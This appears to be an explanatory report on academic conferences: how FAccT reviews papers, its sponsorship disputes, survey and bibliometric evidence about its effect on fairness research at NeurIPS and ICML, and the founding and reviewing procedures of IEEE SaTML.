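The new stage also added work when reviewers were already scarce. Submissions rose by 21% between 2025 and 2026, while the number of reviewers fell from almost 700 to 640. The average reviewer handled 4.4 papers in 2026, up from about 3.3 in 2025 if papers also had three reviews each that year. Some reviewers and area chairs stopped responding, so the program chairs had to chase them and then find emergency replacements. Some reviews were too thin to be useful.

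For 2027, FAccT has extended its review process from three months to almost five. Submissions were due on November 3, 2026, and authors will get final decisions on March 23. Every author must now sign up to review, though the chairs won't use everyone, and failure to follow through can lead to rejection. According to the latest author guide from FAccT (2026), the conference has also added senior area chairs to help keep decisions consistent.

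FAccT now also forbids authors to generate text with a language model, though they may use one to correct grammar if they disclose it. In 2026, some reviewers suspected that authors had used language models to write their papers without admitting it, and spent time policing this that they should have spent judging the research.

### Reviewing across disciplines

More reviewers alone wouldn't solve FAccT's problem, because a paper on discrimination law needs different reviewers from a paper on statistics. At the first conference, each group of subjects had its own chairs. The program chairs now use six "focus areas" to match papers with reviewers, though all papers go through one process.

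The matching of papers to reviewers has been imperfect. In 2025, authors placed more than half of all submissions in "evaluations and evaluation practices", which covers everything from software audits to studies of environmental impact, so the label was little help to the chairs in choosing reviewers. Reviewers and area chairs reached no clear consensus on 150 papers, almost a fifth of the total, and at least one program chair had to examine each one closely. Reviewers also raised ethical concerns about 45 papers, most often because the authors hadn't mentioned approval from an ethics committee. Rules on approval differ between disciplines and countries, so a missing statement may mean only that the authors didn't need approval.

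The focus areas give a rough picture of what FAccT publishes. Of the 325 papers accepted in 2026, 115 were primarily about evaluations, 78 about people's experiences with computing systems, and 32 about building or deploying systems. Another 40 were about power and social practice, 30 about law and policy, and 30 about philosophical and ethical foundations. These last three areas, which draw mainly on law, philosophy, history or the social sciences, made up nearly a third of the program. Computer scientists may have written some of those papers, since the focus areas classify papers by topic rather than by author.

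The organizers have kept the first conference's non-archival option for scholars who publish in journals, but few authors choose it. The 2025 proceedings contained 206 full papers and only 11 abstracts. Many lawyers and philosophers may be content with a conference publication, or may write with computer scientists who need one. Scholars who care most about journals may also not submit to FAccT at all.

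FAccT also hopes to attract people who don't write academic papers. Its CRAFT program (Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency) hosts workshops, debates and practical exercises. One 2026 session, "From Formal Benchmarks to Street-Smart AI Certifications", brought together people from outside the usual evaluation community to discuss who should assess AI and how. CRAFT has its own chairs, who choose sessions from proposals, much as NeurIPS chooses workshops.

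In 2020, activist groups including the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition ran the CtrlZ.AI Zine Fair, a day of stalls and workshops, as a CRAFT event. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) calls it FAccT's most successful attempt to feature activists. The fair took place in a flower shop outside the conference venue in Barcelona, in a room that Google's AI ethics team had rented.

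### The dispute over company money

Young and colleagues also argued that technology companies use FAccT to show their commitment to ethics, and that the conference helps them by publishing company-funded studies alongside critical ones as if all were equally independent. In their view, scholars who submit critical work then lend credibility to research they might reject.

Their main example was a 2021 FAccT paper by Christo Wilson and colleagues on Pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job applicants. Wilson's team at Northeastern University checked the software against the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men pass a test, for example, at least 40 of 100 women should pass. The software met this standard. But Pymetrics had paid the university team and limited the scope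 of the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. Wilson was also on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper.

Wilson and colleagues disclosed these ties in the published version, but Young and colleagues thought that wasn't enough. Reviewers had read the paper without the authors' names and may not have known who paid for it. Young and colleagues also doubted that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. They cited medical research, where studies funded by drug companies are more likely to favor the companies' products even when the methods are sound.

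The example is strong evidence of a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that the audit's result was wrong. The evidence is weaker for Young and colleagues' claim that Pymetrics later used the paper's acceptance in its marketing. The company post they cite, about inviting outside experts into its code, is dated May 2020, before the paper appeared.

They wanted FAccT to lead the creation of a public register of research funding across computing, give activists and advocates a much larger place, perhaps a majority, and host open disagreement between opposing camps. FAccT had already begun to ask for fuller funding disclosures in 2022. Others in the community shared their concern about industry influence, including some respondents to an anonymous survey for *Four Years of FAccT* (2022).

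Barocas and Hildebrandt wrote their review at the request of the executive committee, which asked them to consider taking money only from foundations. Their figures for 2022 suggest that would be hard. Sponsors gave $365,000, almost half of the conference's income, and companies supplied 71% of that. Registration fees brought in only $187,000, and a one-time gift from the ACM covered much of the rest. The venue, streaming, online platform, event management and ACM fee alone cost $336,500. Without outside money, even a conference with only these expenses would have lost about $150,000 (Barocas and Hildebrandt put the gap at nearly $200,000, which doesn't match their own table). FAccT also spent $270,000 on travel support, accessibility grants, diversity scholars and a community keynote, all to help people with little money take part.

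The review argues that foundation funding has problems of its own as an alternative to company sponsorship. Many foundations get their money from technology fortunes or invest in technology companies, and a grant to an academic conference may leave less for the civil society groups that work directly with people harmed by AI. Company sponsorship can also be seen as a tax on the businesses responsible for many of the problems that FAccT studies. But Barocas and Hildebrandt warned that sponsors might influence which questions researchers ask, gain undeserved respectability, drive away people who object to them, or get an advantage in recruitment.

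The steering committee had already tried judging sponsors one by one. In 2022 its members voted down Google and Meta, yet FAccT accepted $75,000 from DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google. Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that such votes punish whichever companies have recently been in the news. They considered detailed ethical criteria but thought these would lead to endless arguments about interpretation and make it look as if FAccT morally approved of every sponsor it accepted. They preferred to leave most decisions to the chairs, let committee members force a vote, and state that accepting money is not an endorsement.

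They also examined the voters' corporate ties. Of the 72 steering committee members, 18 had ties to companies that often sponsor the conference, including seven with ties to Microsoft. One of the seven was Barocas, who worked at Microsoft Research, and the review acknowledges his conflict of interest.

The steering committee turned several of the review's 22 recommendations into bylaws in October 2023. The executive committee can no longer appoint someone who shares an employer with a current member, and it can have only one appointee from a for-profit company at a time. Steering committee members must disclose their funding and financial interests. The conference must publish its expenses and the amount each sponsor gives, and the chairs should aim to keep any one sponsor below 20% of total sponsorship. That target would have required little change in 2022, when the four largest sponsors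 each gave 20.5%.

Barocas and Hildebrandt also wanted members with ties to a sponsor or its direct competitors to stay out of votes on that sponsor, and they proposed limits on the share of money from industry. Neither idea is in the bylaws. The current *Sponsorship Policy* keeps a procedure that favors acceptance. A new or returning sponsor faces a vote only if at least two steering committee members object, and it is accepted unless a majority votes against it. A company that gives $75,000 gets its logo at the venue, up to eight free registrations and access to a list of attendees who agree to share their details, but no say over the program.

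The policy is also less open than the bylaws suggest. The general chairs present a projected budget at the town hall, then share the final figures with members on the conference's Slack after the ACM has closed the accounts.

### What participants want

The argument over funding continued after the new rules. An attendee interviewed on the podcast Computer Says Maybe had asked at a town hall why FAccT accepts money from military contractors. At the 2025 town hall in Athens, the audience gave a standing ovation to someone who raised concerns about corporate funding.

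That applause may have exaggerated the agreement. *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) reports on a poll that ran from June 26 to August 1, 2025. At a CRAFT session in Athens, six participants wrote 33 short statements about what FAccT is and should be. The researchers put these on Polis, an online platform where people can agree, disagree or pass on each statement and add their own. By the end, 128 people had cast more than 4,500 votes, and 59 usable statements remained.

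Among voters, 34% agreed that FAccT should not take sponsorship from big corporations and 43% disagreed. More agreed (38%) than disagreed (28%) with a compromise of accepting only the minimum industry money needed to operate. A larger share, 72%, opposed ending financial support for attendees as a way to cut sponsorship. The same share agreed that FAccT should include more people and topics from outside the US and Europe and scrutinize the prominence of corporate papers, but that statement combined two questions and drew relatively few votes.

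Voters were fairly satisfied with FAccT's range of disciplines. Two-thirds thought it handles interdisciplinary exchange respectfully, and more disagreed than agreed that it focuses mostly on computer science. They were less happy with its geography, and 59% called it US-centric.

The poll is better evidence of the range of opinion than of its exact distribution. The voters were volunteers, their number was equal to about 6.5% of the membership of FAccT's main Slack channel, and someone with several devices could have voted more than once. Early statements received more votes because only nine people came back to vote on new ones. The result does not directly contradict the ovation, since someone can object to a particular sponsor, or to a military contractor, without wanting to ban all large companies.

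Fifty-seven percent of voters passed when asked whether FAccT does well at acting on requests from earlier years. Dudy and colleagues gave the conference's leaders a draft report of the results but couldn't promise participants that anyone would act on it.

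## Fairness research at NeurIPS and ICML after FAccT began

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR published far more fairness research after 2018 than before, which is some evidence that FAccT has not drawn the subject away from mainstream machine learning. In 2024 the three conferences together accepted about twice as many papers on fairness and bias as FAccT did. But interest in the subject grew everywhere in those years, and the three conferences might have published even more without FAccT. No study seems to have measured directly whether FAccT has met its founders' goal to "avoid being an island".

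### What FAccT published in its first four years

The most detailed study of FAccT's output is *Four Years of FAccT*, by Benjamin Laufer and four colleagues at Cornell and Carnegie Mellon. They collected the 224 papers from the 2018 to 2021 conferences, 186 of them full-length and the rest extended abstracts, and labeled each by topic, method and discipline. They also ran a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that often occur together and estimates how much each paper draws on each group. They then built a network of citations to and from FAccT papers and used an algorithm to find clusters in it.

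Fairness was a topic of 69% of the papers, while transparency and accountability each appeared in 26% (a paper could have several topics). Most of the fairness papers compared outcomes between social groups, and few examined whether a procedure was fair. About 61% of all papers came from science and engineering, and 30% from the humanities, social sciences and arts. Machine learning dominated both the topic model and the citation network. One respondent to the team's survey doubted ever having read a FAccT paper unrelated to machine learning.

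Over those four years, papers on law, social science and ethics grew into one of the largest themes in the topic model, and accountability became more prominent every year. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) examined papers from FAccT and from AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, and found that a growing share mentioned that algorithms can affect some groups worse than others.

Early on, FAccT competed with the flagship conferences for the same kind of paper. A statistical method for making a classifier fair, for example, could also have gone to ICML. But FAccT was too small to draw many papers away from them when its overlap with them was greatest. As it grew, it also moved toward work that they rarely publish, such as a study of how courts assign liability for software, which probably couldn't have gone to ICML.

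### The worry about isolation

Laufer and colleagues emailed their survey to 918 people who had written for FAccT, reviewed for it or helped organize it, and 60 replied. Forty-two of them answered an open question about the most important criticisms of FAccT. One concern was that the conference could harm ordinary computer science conferences by isolating people who care about "values-oriented work" from the rest of the technical community.

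The survey shows that this concern exists, but not how common it is or whether it is correct. The study quotes one response and gives no count. Only 6.5% of the people contacted took part, and they may have had stronger opinions than those who ignored the email. Even a random sample of 60 from this group would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, and the survey had no such question about isolation. It also went only to people with ties to FAccT, which excluded researchers who publish only at NeurIPS or ICML and would know best whether they see less fairness work than before.

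Some other answers suggest how isolation might come about. One respondent had heard people at FAccT speak of engineers with "true disdain". Respondents rated the development of algorithms fairly highly for intellectual merit, but rated three other topics higher as priorities for the conference. A researcher with a new fairness algorithm might reasonably conclude that it would be better received at ICML. However, respondents gave FAccT an average of 3.95 out of 5 for exposing its members to ideas from other disciplines, and few of them could have found that exposure at a flagship conference.

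Computer scientists may also stay with technical conferences for reasons largely unrelated to FAccT. For *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024), Fahimi, Russo and colleagues interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe who work on fairness, most of them collaborators on a single EU-funded project. The interviewees had some interest in social and interdisciplinary questions, but writing proposals, finding staff and data, and publishing left them little room to go beyond what their discipline expected.

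According to Fahimi and colleagues, FAccT and AIES encourage interdisciplinary work, while NeurIPS and ICML accept computational work on fairness in their main tracks, special tracks and workshops. Computer scientists have also founded the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing for mathematically rigorous research on social problems. If researchers divide their papers this way, a flagship conference could keep plenty of fairness research but lose contact with the lawyers and sociologists who criticize that research.

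### Fairness papers at the flagship conferences

The longest series of counts comes from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which searches for keywords in papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, FAccT, AIES and AAAI. The table combines figures for all six conferences from HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A paper can count under more than one topic.

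| Year | Fairness and bias | Privacy and data governance | Transparency and explainability | Security and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 57 | 39 | 89 | 162 |
| 2020 | 98 | 124 | 134 | 168 |
| 2021 | 150 | 150 | 189 | 215 |
| 2022 | 169 | 92 | 231 | 285 |
| 2023 | 212 | 213 | 393 | 276 |
| 2024 | 408 | 186 | 355 | 521 |
| 2025 | 462 | 248 | 405 | 641 |

The 2025 edition also divides the fairness papers by conference. In 2024, the three flagships accepted 177 (83 at NeurIPS, 50 at ICLR and 44 at ICML), or 43% of the total across all six conferences. FAccT accepted 83, or 20%, while AAAI accepted 100 and AIES 48.

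All six conferences together had only 57 fairness papers in 2019, so the three flagships had at most 57, and by 2024 their number had at least tripled. The flagships also grew overall, with the NeurIPS main track, for example, accepting 2.8 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. Fairness research therefore probably kept its share of the flagship programs. Its share may have grown, because FAccT and AIES must have published some of the 57 papers.

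Stanford HAI's wider category of "responsible AI", which covers all four topics in the table, made up about 8% of papers at each flagship in 2025. This share has varied considerably from year to year, although Stanford HAI describes it as flat since 2019. Between 2023 and 2024 it fell from 13.8% to 9.0% at NeurIPS and rose from 3.4% to 8.2% at ICML. These large, opposite swings don't suggest a steady loss of papers to FAccT.

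Keyword searches are a crude way to count papers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tested their keywords on papers they had classified by hand. The ethics keywords matched 56% of the papers they should have excluded. Roytburg and Miller then had a language model check each match, which cut the NeurIPS count from 1,970 papers to 1,038 but removed only 43 of 449 papers at ICML, 11 of 613 at ICLR and 29 of 843 at FAccT.

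Stanford HAI uses different keywords, but its NeurIPS figure could be too high for the same reason. Cutting its 2024 fairness counts in the same proportions would leave about 133 papers at the flagships and 80 at FAccT, so the flagships would still be well ahead. The keywords probably miss some papers too, since they matched only 67% of FAccT's 2025 papers, almost all of which should concern responsible AI in some way.

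After their check, Roytburg and Miller had 2,046 papers on safety or ethics from the three flagships between 2020 and 2025, about 6% of everything those conferences published, and 814 from FAccT. The data leave out NeurIPS and ICML for 2025. The figures for each conference don't separate safety from ethics, but across all 12 conferences in the study, 2,959 papers matched only ethics keywords. The three specialist conferences, FAccT, AIES and the security conference SaTML, contributed 1,461 papers in total, so at least 1,498 of the ethics papers, just over half, must have appeared at general conferences on AI or language processing.

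Authors choose a subject area when they submit to NeurIPS, so papers can be counted without relying on keywords for the one year where these choices are available. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, obtained them for all 1,898 papers at the 2020 conference. Authors filed 77 papers, or 4%, under "social aspects of machine learning". FAccT published fewer papers than that in a typical year, with an average of 56 from 2018 to 2021. The NeurIPS heading covers more than fairness, but it misses fairness papers whose authors chose "theory" or "algorithms" instead.

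FAccT's output then rose sharply. *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023), a study of which countries and populations FAccT research covers, started from 416 papers published between 2018 and 2022. Subtracting the 224 papers published in the first four years leaves about 190 for 2022.

In 2020, the NeurIPS program chairs required every paper to include a statement on its broader impact, including possible harms, so even authors who didn't work on social questions had to consider them. Reviewers could refer a worrying paper to a group of ethics experts. Ashurst and colleagues found that privacy and fairness were common themes in the statements. But the average statement was only 169 words long, and authors wrote more about benefits than harms. They effectively opted out in about 10% of all papers and 25% of theory papers. The longest statement, at more than 4,300 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language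 model GPT-3.

In 2021, the NeurIPS chairs replaced the separate statement with a checklist that still asked whether authors had discussed negative effects on society. The chairs clearly hadn't left such questions to another conference, though the policy doesn't show that FAccT influenced them.

Researchers who survey the field have also continued to look beyond FAccT. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) covers fairness papers published between 2014 and June 2021 at FAccT, AIES, all three flagships, the data mining conference KDD and the computer vision conference CVPR. Its researchers evidently expected to miss important work if they read only the specialist conferences.

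### Workshops and awards

Fairness researchers also kept getting workshops accepted at NeurIPS and ICML. The fifth FAT/ML workshop met at ICML in 2018, and a series called "Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of ..." met at NeurIPS every year from 2020 to 2024, each time with a different focus, such as causality, privacy or metrics. Nobody seems to have published a complete count of fairness workshops at the three flagship conferences, so it is hard to say whether their number grew as fast as the conferences did.

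Some fairness papers have won the highest awards at ICML. In 2018, one of the two best paper awards went to *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, by Lydia Liu and colleagues, including Hardt, who co-organized the first FAT/ML workshop. They asked whether, over time, decisions made under fairness rules help the people those rules are meant to protect.

Liu and colleagues' main example is lending. Suppose that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying would lose 15 points on average, because 0.6 × 75 is 45 and 0.4 × 150 is 60. Borrowers gain on average only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. A bank that maximizes profit might turn down everyone below that level. A rule that makes the bank approve equal shares of two groups could push it to lend to many people in the poorer group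 who are likely to default, which would lower that group's average score. They worked out when such rules help, do nothing or cause harm.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* was a runner-up for the award that year. It proposed a way to protect minority groups from high error rates even when the developer doesn't know who belongs to those groups.

The 2018 awards can't show how FAccT affected ICML, because the authors submitted their papers at about the time of the first FAT* conference. A more useful example is *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, which won an outstanding paper award at ICML 2025 and examines when better predictions help governments find the people in greatest need. By then FAccT was well established and might have been a natural venue for the paper. Award committees choose only a handful of papers from thousands, so these cases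 show that fairness research could still rank among the best work at a flagship conference, but not how often it did.

### Shared authors and citations

Paper counts don't show whether the same people publish at both kinds of conference. No study seems to have counted how many FAccT authors also publish at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, or how often papers at those conferences cite FAccT.

In the citation network in *Four Years of FAccT*, the most-cited paper in the cluster on fairness and machine learning is by Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro, published at NeurIPS in 2016. Another NeurIPS paper from that year is the most cited in the cluster on bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. The most-cited paper in the cluster on bias in computer vision is "Gender Shades", from the first FAT* conference.

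FAccT papers and flagship papers therefore belong to a common literature. But the network draws on two incomplete databases and combines papers that cite FAccT with papers that FAccT authors cite, so it can't show how much attention flagship authors pay to FAccT. It could look dense even if FAccT authors cited NeurIPS papers and NeurIPS authors didn't cite FAccT, in which case FAccT would have little reach.

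Roytburg and Miller instead studied co-authorship in the 6,442 papers on safety or ethics that remained after their checks. These papers had 20,690 authors, and they classified each one as working on safety, ethics or a mixture according to the keywords in that person's papers. To map who works with whom, they kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection.

Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. The figure is 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. The overall figure can be higher than both because a collaboration between a safety author and an ethics author counts in both groups' figures but only once in the total. For every 100 such collaborations, the two groups' percentages imply about 277 among safety authors and 214 among ethics authors, so 491 of 591 collaborations, or 83.1%, are within one field.

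This calculation excludes ties to authors with mixed interests, who make up 51% of the network. The headline figure therefore covers only people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, and it exaggerates the division in the field as a whole. Those people are still divided, since only about half of their ties would have stayed within a field if they had chosen each other at random.

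Another of their measures complicates the idea of two closed camps. Within five co-authorship steps, 23.6% of pairs of safety authors were connected, compared with 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors and 16.9% of mixed pairs. An ethics author was therefore slightly more likely to be connected to a safety author than to another ethics author. Ethics research looks more like a loose collection of small groups than a single closed community.

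None of these figures compares FAccT with the flagships, because an ethics paper counts as ethics whether it appeared at FAccT or at NeurIPS. If a researcher had moved all her work from ICML to FAccT in 2022 and kept the same co-authors, the 83.1% would not have changed. Roytburg and Miller's collection covers both kinds of conference, so someone could use its author lists to find the share of FAccT authors who also published at a flagship each year. That share would still leave out researchers who read FAccT papers without ever writing with a FAccT author.

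### What would have happened without FAccT

Even a full count of shared authors and citations wouldn't show how FAccT affected fairness research at NeurIPS and ICML. While FAccT was growing, companies deployed more machine learning, journalists and governments took up algorithmic discrimination, and NeurIPS and ICML grew to several times their earlier size. The number of fairness papers at both would have increased even without FAccT. FAccT could have slowed that increase by giving authors another place to publish, or sped it up by drawing more people into the subject.

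FAccT directly took at most 32% of the fairness papers that the flagships could have published in 2024. The flagships published 177, and would have published 260 if all 83 of FAccT's fairness papers had appeared there instead. The true loss was probably much smaller, because flagship reviewers reject about three-quarters of submissions and many FAccT papers rely on interviews or legal analysis. If a quarter of the 83 would have been accepted, the flagships lost about 21 papers, or roughly a tenth.

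The indirect effects are harder to put a limit on. A researcher who moves to FAccT may also stop reviewing for ICML, organizing workshops there and talking to colleagues who had never thought about discrimination. Another may discover fairness research at FAccT and then write about it for NeurIPS.

Totals can also rise while particular researchers leave. According to Stanford HAI, responsible AI papers from the United States at the six conferences fell from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while those from China rose from 322 to 812. If some American researchers had left the flagships for FAccT, newcomers from elsewhere could have more than replaced them. The reversal is so abrupt that a change in method may explain part of it, especially since the previous year's edition counted 669 American papers for 2024, not 788.

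The closest available test would compare the growth in fairness papers at NeurIPS and ICML with the growth in papers on a similar topic that had no large conference of its own, from several years before 2018 to several years after. If fairness papers tripled while papers on the other topic increased sixfold, FAccT might have held fairness back at those conferences. If both increased sixfold, FAccT is unlikely to have drawn many fairness papers away. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that the two topics would have grown at the same rate without FAccT. Comparing their growth before 2018 would help to check that assumption.

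Stanford HAI's figures allow a rough comparison between topics. From 2019 to 2025, fairness papers increased 8.1 times, privacy papers 6.4 times, transparency papers 4.6 times, and security and safety papers 4.0 times. Fairness grew fastest, which counts against the idea that FAccT drew fairness papers away from NeurIPS and ICML. But these totals include FAccT's own papers, and they begin a year after the first FAT* conference, so there is no earlier period to compare. The other topics are also imperfect controls, because transparency is part of FAccT's name, and privacy and security researchers have long had their own conferences.

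A second test could follow researchers who published fairness papers at NeurIPS or ICML before 2018. If those who started publishing at FAccT went on to publish less at NeurIPS and ICML than similar researchers who didn't, the new conference may have drawn them away. But people who chose FAccT may already have been turning toward law or policy, which could also explain the difference. Roytburg and Miller's collection starts in 2020, too late for either test, but the NeurIPS and ICML proceedings are public and go back far enough for both.

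## IEEE SaTML: a conference between machine learning and computer security

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning could already publish at the flagship machine learning conferences or the large computer security conferences. But reviewers at the two looked for different kinds of evidence, and neither audience saw all of the work. In 2023, some of these researchers started the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). It remains small, and the field's leading researchers still send much of their work to the older conferences.

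### Two standards of evidence

The best-known attack on machine learning is the adversarial example, an input altered to make a classifier get it wrong. Machine learning researchers usually treat it as a mathematical problem. The attacker can add any change δ to an image as long as its size stays within a limit, written ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, and the classifier is robust for that image if no permitted change alters its answer. Researchers call the set of permitted images an Lp ball. When *p* is infinity, the limit applies to each pixel separately, so if pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, the attacker can make every pixel up to 8 steps lighter or darker. Because the definition is exact, researchers can compare defenses on a common benchmark and sometimes prove that one works.

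Security researchers start from a threat model, which sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Someone trying to get an advertisement past an ad blocker has no reason to keep every pixel within 8 intensity levels of the original. A malware author can change a file a great deal, as long as the program still runs. A proof that a classifier withstands every change within an Lp ball, meaning a fixed distance from the original input, is little help against either attacker. But a successful attack on one commercial product may impress a security reviewer, while a machine learning reviewer may question what general lesson it offers.

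The organizers of *Towards Trustworthy ML*, a workshop at ICLR in April 2020, tried to bring machine learning and computer security together. They complained in their abstract that much research on security and privacy concentrated on mathematically convenient problems that were hard to connect with threats to real systems. They invited work on attackers who aren't confined to Lp balls, on classifiers that can answer "don't know" instead of guessing, and on "friendly" attacks that people could use to protect themselves from intrusive software. Nicolas Papernot, then at Google Brain, and Florian Tramèr of Stanford chaired the workshop and organized it with Carmela Troncoso, Nicholas Carlini and Shibani Santurkar.

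The workshop, which moved online from Addis Ababa, had a broad range of speakers. Zico Kolter talked about robustness, Lujo Bauer about attacks under real-world constraints, and Timnit Gebru, co-author of "Gender Shades", about how researchers collect data on people. The 16 accepted papers covered a narrower range of topics. Judging by their titles, about ten studied how robust models are to altered inputs, mostly in the familiar mathematical style. One of the exceptions, "Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning", came from a group that included legal scholars and the security expert Bruce Schneier.

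The workshop limited papers to four pages and published no proceedings. This suited the preliminary ideas the organizers had asked for, but researchers with full-length results still had to choose between a flagship machine learning conference and a security conference.

### The founding

On May 20, 2022, Papernot announced a new conference in a post to a machine learning mailing list, *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022). He and Patrick McDaniel, a computer security researcher, were its first program chairs. They wanted to study the vulnerabilities of machine learning systems in theory and practice, and to help develop "a unified, coherent scientific community" around trustworthy systems.

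The founders defined trustworthiness broadly, including fairness, accountability and transparency, the three words in FAccT's name, as well as attacks, defenses and privacy. Recent calls for papers no longer list accountability or transparency, and they combine fairness with interpretability, the study of how models reach their answers. For 2027 the organizers added the use of machine learning in cybersecurity. The original list may have been too broad for the papers the conference received, or the organizers may have decided that FAccT already covered the subjects they dropped.

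SaTML is institutionally part of the computer security field. Its sponsor is the security and privacy committee (TCSP) of the IEEE, a large professional society for engineers. The committee also sponsors the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), a leading computer security conference. IEEE TCSP (2022) listed SaTML as a new sponsored conference, and the IEEE publishes its proceedings. The committee also provides its conferences with web space, mailing lists and the reviewing system HotCRP. SaTML's organizers took submissions through OpenReview for the first conference, as the flagships do, but had switched to HotCRP by the third.

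This arrangement spared the founders some of the work of starting a conference and gave an unknown event a recognizable name. Papernot chaired the second conference with Troncoso, who had helped organize the ICLR workshop. In *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024* (Wyllie, 2024), an account of the conference by one of Papernot's students, he said he was excited that a community that had begun to form at workshops and at machine learning and security conferences now had "its own home".

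### Growth from 2023 to 2027

| Dates | Place | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 8–10, 2023 | Raleigh | 152 | 40 | 26% | 140 |
| April 9–11, 2024 | Toronto | 158 | 34 | 22% | 163 |
| April 9–11, 2025 | Copenhagen | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| March 23–25, 2026 | Munich | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
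| Early May 2027 | Reykjavik | Not public | – | – | – |

The figures for Raleigh are from IEEE TCSP (2023) and those for Toronto are from IEEE TCSP (2025). Neither report mentions whether the submission counts include desk-rejected papers. IEEE TCSP (2024) put attendance in Toronto at 200, probably an estimate that the committee later corrected.

SaTML drew 140 people for 40 papers in its first year, so authors and their colleagues may have made up much of the audience. The first FAT* conference drew 450 people for 17 papers, and it attracted policymakers and practitioners who had no paper to present. In 2024, SaTML was about the same size as CSF, a long-running IEEE symposium on the theory of computer security, which had 165 attendees and 45 papers.

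Submissions to SaTML barely rose between its first two conferences, even though the field was expanding quickly. For comparison, submissions to IEEE S&P rose from 1,147 in 2023 to 1,463 in 2024 and 1,740 in 2025.

SaTML has evidently grown since then, but it is hard to tell by how much. The proceedings of the Copenhagen conference, *2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML 2025)* (2025), fill 1,026 pages in two volumes. If papers averaged 15 to 20 pages with references and appendices, that would be about 50 to 70 papers.

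According to IEEE SaTML's *Program* for the 2026 conference in Munich, every accepted submission gets a poster, and the posters are numbered from 1 to 123. If the numbering has no gaps, SaTML accepted more than three times as many papers in 2026 as in 2024. But only 21 papers had talks on the first of the three days. At that rate the whole conference would have had room for about 63 talks, so either many papers were presented only as posters or the numbering has gaps.

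The 2027 conference will have workshops as well as papers and competitions. One workshop, WICE, will meet in Reykjavik on May 3 to discuss how to reward people who contribute data or computing to a shared model. It accepts papers of up to six pages. SaTML can now host early meetings on new topics, as ICLR did for SaTML's founders in 2020.

### How SaTML selects papers

SaTML accepts three kinds of paper. Research papers present new work in up to 12 pages, not counting references and appendices. Position papers can be as short as five pages. "Systematization of knowledge" (SoK) papers, a custom of security conferences, must do more than survey the literature. They organize an existing area of research, for instance by proposing a new classification or testing a common belief against the evidence.

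One SoK paper at the Munich conference was about data minimization, the legal principle that an organization should collect only the data it needs. Researchers had developed many relevant techniques without connecting them to the principle. Robin Staab and colleagues put these techniques into a common framework that sets out who might misuse the data and at which points a developer could reduce the amount of data. The framework is useful to engineers trying to follow the law, but a reviewer looking for a new method might see no contribution.

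According to IEEE SaTML's *3rd IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, each paper submitted to the 2025 conference first received two reviews. The program chairs then rejected papers for which they saw no path to acceptance and sent the rest to more reviewers. If 150 papers came in, each normally needing four reviews, and the chairs rejected 60 after two, reviewers would write 480 reviews instead of 600. Authors rejected at this stage would also get their answer weeks earlier and could submit elsewhere. The drawback is that two reviewers who misunderstand a paper can end its chances before anyone else reads it, and its authors can't reply.

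The remaining papers enter a two-week discussion phase, in which authors exchange anonymous messages with their reviewers, answer questions and revise the paper. Reviewers can then check whether an added experiment or a clearer threat model solves the problem. Authors also respond to reviews at flagship conferences, but reviewers there decide mainly on the version they first read.

After the discussion, the chairs accept each paper, reject it or invite a major revision. Authors invited to revise get a list of what the reviewers expect, and the same reviewers judge the new version. For the 2027 conference, authors will have from December 16 to January 21 to finish the revision, according to IEEE SaTML's *5th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2026). FAccT introduced revisions in 2026 and is combining them with the authors' replies for 2027, as Jacobs, Gama and colleagues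 explain in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (2026).

Nearly all of this comes from computer security. SaTML's description of an accepted paper closely follows that of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, and IEEE S&P's European sister conference, Euro S&P, also rejects weak papers after a first round of review. At NDSS, another leading security conference, 87% of the papers sent back for major revisions in 2025 were eventually accepted. SaTML doesn't seem to have published an equivalent figure.

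SaTML's strictest rule required authors to attach the unedited reviews of any paper that another conference had rejected, and to explain how they had dealt with them. The chairs could reject a paper without further review if its authors tried to get around this, for example by changing only the title. Because acceptance depends partly on chance, authors have reason to keep resubmitting an unchanged paper until it is accepted. Such a rule makes that harder and saves reviewers from finding the same faults again, but it may also prejudice them against a good paper that was unlucky the first time.

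Such papers are probably common at SaTML because its deadline falls soon after NeurIPS decisions. NeurIPS promised its 2026 decisions by September 24, and SaTML's full papers were due on September 29. An author who had registered an abstract with SaTML by September 22 would have had only a few days to respond to the NeurIPS reviews.

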